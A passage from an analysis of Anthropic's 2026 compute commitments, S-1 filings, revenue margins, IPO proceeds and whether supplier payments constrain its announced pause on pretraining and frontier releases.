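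Better Data Center Project also mentions that some analysts expect Anthropic to secure 30 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic would have to roughly double the capacity it had signed by October 2026, so the forecast depends on future negotiations.

### Why the dollar totals differ

Between September and November 2026, the published total of Anthropic's commitments rose from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the increase comes from differences in what each total includes, though Anthropic also signed more contracts during that time.

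| Published | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | $517 billion | Computing deals since October 2025, collected by The Information |
| 29 September | $518 billion | Six partners named in a draft of the S-1 |
| 26 October | $542 to $567 billion | $417 billion of agreements plus an estimate for later TPUs |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven contracts described in the S-1 |
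| After 26 October | About $800 billion | Probably a sum of overlapping categories |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The first two totals are almost identical, but they count different things. The September draft's minimums were $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, according to KSL. Adding $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and about $20 billion for AMD gives $518 billion. That total leaves out TeraWulf, Riot and Nscale, whose contracts are together worth $73 billion, so its match with The Information's figure doesn't confirm either number.

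Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion includes $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left that estimate out of its table of commitments, as Global Data Center Hub points out, so it doesn't belong in a total of signed obligations. Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed the other $417 billion on 31 December 2025. This can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to only about $105 billion at the end of that year.

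Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion across seven contracts and found that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70 percent) of it. These figures are useful for the largest suppliers but omit smaller landlords and cloud companies.

The totals of around $800 billion probably came from adding three figures in the October S-1:

- $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at 30 June
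- $321.4 billion of leases that had not started at 30 June
- about $245 billion of minimum obligations added after that date

These come to $832 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so this sum counts some money twice. Anthropic left its own total blank and warned on the cover of its October filing that the information was "not complete and may be changed".

One week later, on 2 November, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo reports that it gave a total of $895.4 billion, covering purchase commitments and leases signed "as of and after September 30, 2026". EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a total of $900.9 billion, from a further amendment on 10 November.

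The November figure is the best total for everything Anthropic has signed, since it covers all suppliers and comes from the company itself. It also includes agreements from October, and some existing contracts grew. Google's minimum, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the first filing and the amendment. Adding the excluded TPU estimate would bring the total to slightly more than $1 trillion.

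### Purchase commitments, leases and conditions

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy at least a certain amount. Under its contract with Google, Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than $121.3 billion by July 2033. Amazon's contract has a similar term, and Microsoft's minimum is $44.9 billion. The three cloud minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31 percent of the $895.4 billion.

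A lease gives Anthropic the use of particular equipment or a particular building. It counts as "not yet begun" until the supplier hands over the equipment or building. "Lease" has a broader meaning in accounting than in ordinary speech, because US rules can treat a contract for computers as a lease if the customer controls specific machines. Renting dedicated servers in somebody else's data center may therefore qualify.

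At 30 June, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up about $271 billion from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the total is probably for computers, since Anthropic signed its two best-known building leases, with TeraWulf and Riot, only after 30 June. The total therefore doesn't measure how much building capacity Anthropic has secured.

In the same half-year it recorded $482 million of capital spending, meaning spending on property and equipment it would own. The lease total was 667 times larger, but that ratio exaggerates the gap because the lease total includes every payment over the full length of each contract, while the capital spending covers one half-year. Even if the leases ran for 20 years on average, they would still cost $8 billion every half-year, about 17 times the capital spending.

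Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic expects capital spending and leases to make up more of its infrastructure investment in the future. The $3.4 billion purchase of gas generators should make the next figures quite different.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments may never turn into payments, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's commentary. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the same figure. In some of these arrangements, a party can end the contract. Others start only if certain conditions are met, such as the supplier finding the money or a site. Without these arrangements, the total is $681.6 billion.

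The SpaceX deals could account for more than half of the conditional amount, because Anthropic can leave most of them with 90 days' notice. If the conditional amount includes all $120.5 billion of those deals, about $93 billion remains for suppliers that still have to meet a condition and for other contracts with an early exit. Part of that remainder may be for data centers that nobody has started building.

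Firm commitments also depend on suppliers delivering the capacity. Sean notes that Anthropic can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft doesn't provide the capacity, and that Microsoft said in October that some of the computers it rents from other companies were running late. A dollar total shows how much Anthropic has agreed to pay if its suppliers deliver, but it is a poor guide to how many gigawatts Anthropic will have in a given year.

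### What the payments after 2030 suggest

The timing of the payments suggests that Anthropic may have leased buildings it has not announced. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion between 2031 and 2045. Contracts for chips and cloud computing rarely last that long, while those for buildings and power often do.

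The next table estimates how much of the later money the known contracts account for. It spreads each contract's cost evenly over its term and assumes Anthropic pays about $2 million per megawatt per year for the Fluidstack buildings.

| Contracts | Payments from 2031 onward |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $118 billion |
| Broadcom chip leases | $55 billion |
| Fluidstack buildings | $30 billion |
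| Nscale and Volta | $25 billion |
| TeraWulf and Riot | $24 billion |
| Not explained by known contracts | $197 billion |

If the unexplained $197 billion were all for rent and electricity over 15 years, at Kentucky prices of about $3.0 million per megawatt per year, it would pay for roughly 4.4 gigawatts. Anthropic would then have contracts for about 6.4 gigawatts of buildings it controls, three times the amount in public announcements.

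This rough estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Some of the $197 billion could be for cloud capacity from suppliers that haven't announced their deals, or for power plants that serve the sites already counted. Some of it probably belongs to the conditional contracts. The Google and Amazon minimums may also rise over time, which would move more of their cost past 2030.

But such large payments in the 2030s and 2040s are hard to explain without some unannounced buildings. Those buildings would also help explain where Anthropic plans to put 4.6 gigawatts of chips. And a company that tries to secure buildings before it orders chips should have more space than hardware. Anthropic therefore probably controls between 2 and 6 gigawatts of capacity, nearly all of it not yet open.

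## Whether revenue can carry the commitments

Anthropic earns several times what it pays for the computers that serve its customers, but most of its computing goes to research. For the 12 months after 30 September 2026, it owed its suppliers slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The money from its November share sale would carry it through a year or two of slow growth. To keep paying its suppliers later in the decade, it needs far more revenue than it had in 2026.

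### What one site could earn

Parekh, drawing on Vaughan, reports that investors and analysts expect the 245 megawatts of usable compute power at River Bend, in Louisiana, to bring Anthropic at least $1.3 billion in revenue a month. Renting the chips from a cloud provider would cost about $200 million a month, leaving a gross margin of $1.1 billion, or 85 percent of revenue.

Anthropic won't rent these computers from a cloud provider, but its actual costs should be similar. Hut 8's $7 billion lease averages $39 million a month. TPUs at the price of the first chip vehicle would add about $163 million, and electricity perhaps $12 million. That comes to $214 million a month before any fee for Fluidstack, which gives a margin of 84 percent.

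The revenue figure is much less certain. It is based on the assumptions that every computer serves customers, that there are always enough customers to keep them all busy, and that prices don't fall.

| Change to the estimate | Monthly revenue | Monthly cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,300 million | $200 million | 85% |
| Customers use 70 percent of the capacity on average | $910 million | $200 million | 78% |
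| Half of the site does research | $650 million | $200 million | 69% |
| Prices fall by half and usage stays the same | $650 million | $200 million | 69% |
| All three changes together | $228 million | $200 million | 12% |

The site could absorb any one of these changes easily, but all three together would wipe out most of the profit.

The estimate also counts all of the $1.3 billion as new revenue, which is right only while Anthropic is turning customers away. It was doing so in April 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), it capped usage during peak hours and scheduled its training around them. If Anthropic ever had enough computers to meet demand, a new site would mostly take over work from older ones, and Anthropic would be paying for both.

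Electricity prices hardly affect the result. Parekh cites the energy analyst Hans Royal, who calculates that the most advanced AI companies could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour and still earn a return, compared with a typical wholesale price of $50. That figure looks too high for River Bend, where $1.3 billion a month comes to about $7,300 per megawatt-hour of computing. Even so, doubling the site's electricity bill would lower its margin by only about one percentage point.

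### Why the whole company earns less

River Bend would earn $6.50 for each dollar of chip rent. Anthropic as a whole earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies.

Research spending explains most of the gap. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year went to serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the total.

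Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, or 6.8 times the cost of serving customers. That 85 percent margin matches the estimate for River Bend, so the analysts seem to have assumed that the new site will be about as profitable as Anthropic's existing computers. Dividing the same revenue by all $8.9 billion gives only $1.82 per dollar.

(Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research in the same period, which can't be right if the whole computing bill was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion may be Anthropic's entire research budget, including salaries.)

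Research is a normal cost of staying in business for Anthropic, so the 85 percent margin is a poor guide to its long-term profit. If the company cut research for a few months, it could look extremely profitable, but its customers would soon find better models elsewhere. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes estimated Anthropic's margin at 44 percent before the company published its accounts. He thinks it must reach 70 percent to justify the share price investors were expecting.

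The 44 percent is very close to the 45 percent of first-half revenue that remained after all computing costs, including research. If that is what Rolfes meant, Anthropic would need to earn $3.33 for each dollar of computing, well above the figure for its best quarter so far.

### The third-quarter loss

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
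| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.7 billion loss | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

In the third quarter, revenue grew 47 percent, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo, the company blamed this "primarily" on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching program.

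The donation charges used no cash in the quarter, and they are larger than the $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. Sacra's margins excluding donations and employees' stock imply that Anthropic made a profit of about $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.5 billion in the third. On that measure, profit still rose, but much more slowly than revenue.

The $5.0 billion for short-term computing was an ordinary expense for computers Anthropic used, and it made up half of the quarter's computing bill. Most of it probably went to SpaceX, since the contract Willison quotes costs $3.75 billion a quarter.

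Anthropic doesn't say how much more it pays for short-term computing than under its multi-year contracts. If the price was 50 percent higher, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra to get computing sooner, and if it was double, the extra cost was $2.5 billion. In either case, Anthropic would have made an operating profit at long-term contract prices and earned between $2.07 and $2.30 per dollar of computing. The short-term deals can therefore account for the whole fall from $2.08. Leased data centers should reduce this extra cost as they open, if Anthropic then gives up the short-term computers.

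Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Nearly all of it ($21.9 billion) came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which became more expensive on paper as Anthropic's own value rose. That paper loss has almost no bearing on whether Anthropic can pay for data centers.

### What Anthropic owes in the next year

Anthropic had to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is 104 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, and 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter spending on computing.

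To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar it spends on computing, Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue over those 12 months. Revenue would have to grow by about 25 percent every quarter. By Sacra's estimates, it grew almost that fast between July and the end of October, when annualized revenue rose from $65 billion to $80 billion, or 23 percent in roughly three months.

Sean points out that Anthropic pays the big cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so a late data center would delay some of its payments along with the revenue.

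Payments on the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 will rise after September 2027, to an average of about $117 billion a year. Parekh reports that Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. That would be $1.60 to $1.70 per dollar owed, so even if Anthropic meets its forecast, it will be about as stretched as it was in the third quarter of 2026. It will probably also sign more contracts before 2028.

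Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. The Register, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), predicts that these commitments will make Anthropic burn through enormous amounts of cash, but that hadn't happened by September. The commitments have also grown no faster than revenue. They rose 8.6-fold, from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to $900.9 billion in November, while annualized revenue rose 8.9-fold, from $9 billion to $80 billion.

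### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its obligations. Customers who pay by usage accounted for 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, a fifth of what it owed its suppliers over the next year.

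Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue over the nine months, although their share fell to 21 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Removing all of these customers would cost it $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion in revenue a year at the third quarter's rate.

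In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies as entering a "sticker shock phase". It cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in the next quarter, down from 144 percent the quarter before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to competition. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models that year, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that summer is a slow season, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Competition is a more hopeful explanation than a general loss of interest in AI, because Anthropic can win customers back with a better model, but it also shows how quickly customers can leave.

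Anthropic's main answer is that it has more demand than it can serve. That was clearly true for most of 2026, and it means Anthropic could lose some customers without any computers sitting idle. But excess demand doesn't protect it against a general fall in demand, because the excess would disappear first.

Anthropic has also tried to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they can't cancel. Customers promise to spend a minimum amount and in return get cheaper tokens, the small pieces of text by which Anthropic measures usage. Contracted revenue grew by 28 percent in the third quarter, more slowly than total revenue, so these contracts were not yet making the business noticeably more predictable. The discounts also lower Anthropic's margin.

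Some of Anthropic's own obligations, including the SpaceX agreement, are conditional or can end early. These terms are valuable, but they cover less than a quarter of the total and don't apply to the large minimum spending commitments to cloud providers.

Amodei described a more general safeguard at a conference in December 2025, saying that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. Axios reports that Amodei would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much computing. The approach is sensible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published the scenario. Anthropic also has very little history from which to estimate a 10th percentile, since its revenue has just grown ninefold in ten months.

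### The share sale

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors wanted more shares than that, so on 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million.

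The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, and the chip manufacturers Micron and TSMC, or their subsidiaries, bought another $26.0 billion of shares directly from Anthropic at the same price. At least the first five supply Anthropic or make the chips it uses, so much of their money will come back to them as payment for computing.

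The shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which called the offering the largest in history. They closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees from the two sales, enough for 20 months of payments at the coming year's rate. It already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which brings the total to about $250 billion. It also had $14.8 billion of unused bank credit.

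Anthropic also earns interest on its cash. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) points out that this interest came to $1.1 billion in the first half of the year, more than the company's operating loss, but that it will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash.

### If growth slows

The next table shows what would happen over the 12 months from October 2026 at different rates of growth. It assumes Anthropic pays the full $70.7 billion and spends another $18 billion on everything else, which is the third quarter's rate of such spending, excluding donations and employees' stock.

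| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over 12 months | Left after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $122 billion | $33 billion |
| 10 percent | $87 billion | −$2 billion |
| None | $68 billion | −$21 billion |
| −10 percent | $52 billion | −$36 billion |

Anthropic would break even if its revenue grew about 11 percent a quarter, less than half its recent pace. If revenue didn't grow, the company would lose $21 billion, less than a tenth of its cash.

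A longer slump would be much more serious. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the larger payments after September 2027 would push the annual shortfall to about $68 billion, and Anthropic's cash would run out around the end of 2030. This estimate leaves out taxes, interest and any new contracts, and Anthropic would surely leave SpaceX and cut research long before then. But lenders would also see the problem coming, which would make it harder for Anthropic to finance chips for the buildings it had already leased. Broadcom and Google would have to pay some of the lenders if Anthropic defaulted.

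Rent for its own data centers is a small part of Anthropic's commitments. At about $2 million per megawatt per year, the 2 gigawatts of buildings that Anthropic is known to control would cost $4 billion a year once they were all open. That is equal to 6 percent of what it owes in the coming year, most of which is for chips and cloud computing.

### If prices fall

Token prices have been falling, and 22V Research expects the average to fall further. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and Chinese companies offer cheaper models that customers can run through other providers.

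If prices for usage-based customers halved and those customers used no more than before, Anthropic's annual revenue would drop from $68 billion to $41 billion, and the shortfall over the next 12 months would be about $48 billion. Anthropic could survive a shortfall of that size for one year, but not for many.

But customers usually buy more when prices fall. Revenue would hold steady if they used twice as many tokens. If each chip still produced the same number of tokens, serving customers would take 54 percent of today's computing capacity instead of 27 percent, and research would lose more than a third of its computers. Research would keep all of them if better chips and software doubled the output of each megawatt.

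A price cut can leave Anthropic's margin intact if it follows an improvement in efficiency, but a cut made only to match a competitor shrinks the margin. So far, customers have bought enough to make up for lower prices. According to Sacra, price cuts lowered revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of the 10-gigawatt goal. Each year, 10 gigawatts of usable compute power would cost Anthropic about $20 billion in rent for buildings, $80 billion for TPUs and $6 billion for electricity, or $106 billion in total. If 27 percent of the computers served customers and earned as much per megawatt as analysts expect at River Bend, annual revenue would be $172 billion. At half the price per token, it would be $86 billion, and Anthropic would lose money before paying salaries. The plan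 therefore depends on getting more tokens from each megawatt or using a larger share of the computers for customers.

### Whether the payments make it harder to slow down

On 30 November 2026, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, and alignment means getting it to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

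The delay to pretraining probably cost little. At its first-half share of 73 percent, research uses about $550 million of computing a week, or $3.3 billion over six weeks, but the delay should cost far less than that because smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic can also use some of the freed computers to serve customers, which could even raise revenue for a while if demand still exceeds capacity.

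The pause on releases could cost much more if it lasts. Anthropic still earns money from its existing models, but customers can move to a competitor's newer ones, as they seem to have done in the third quarter. A long pause would resemble the no-growth case, which Anthropic could afford for a year, but several years would use up most of its cash. Anthropic says in the S-1, as quoted by Kahn, that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

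A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wanted any further restraint to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. The November delay shows that Mowshowitz was a little too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would slow down on its own, but six weeks is too short to show whether it would accept a serious loss of revenue.

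Anthropic may have to decide fairly soon. According to Rijo, the November amendment contained a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by AI. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules.

Shareholders probably can't stop Anthropic from slowing down. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argued in June that going public would force the company to deliver predictable growth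 and profits.

Anthropic's suppliers can constrain it more than its shareholders can. Its legal form changes what the directors owe investors, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft can demand their minimum payments whatever the reason for a slowdown. These fixed payments make a long pause harder, even though the share sale made a short one easier.

Leased buildings are less of an obstacle than the other commitments, as long as Anthropic hasn't yet ordered the chips, because the rent is about a fifth of what a building full of TPUs would cost.
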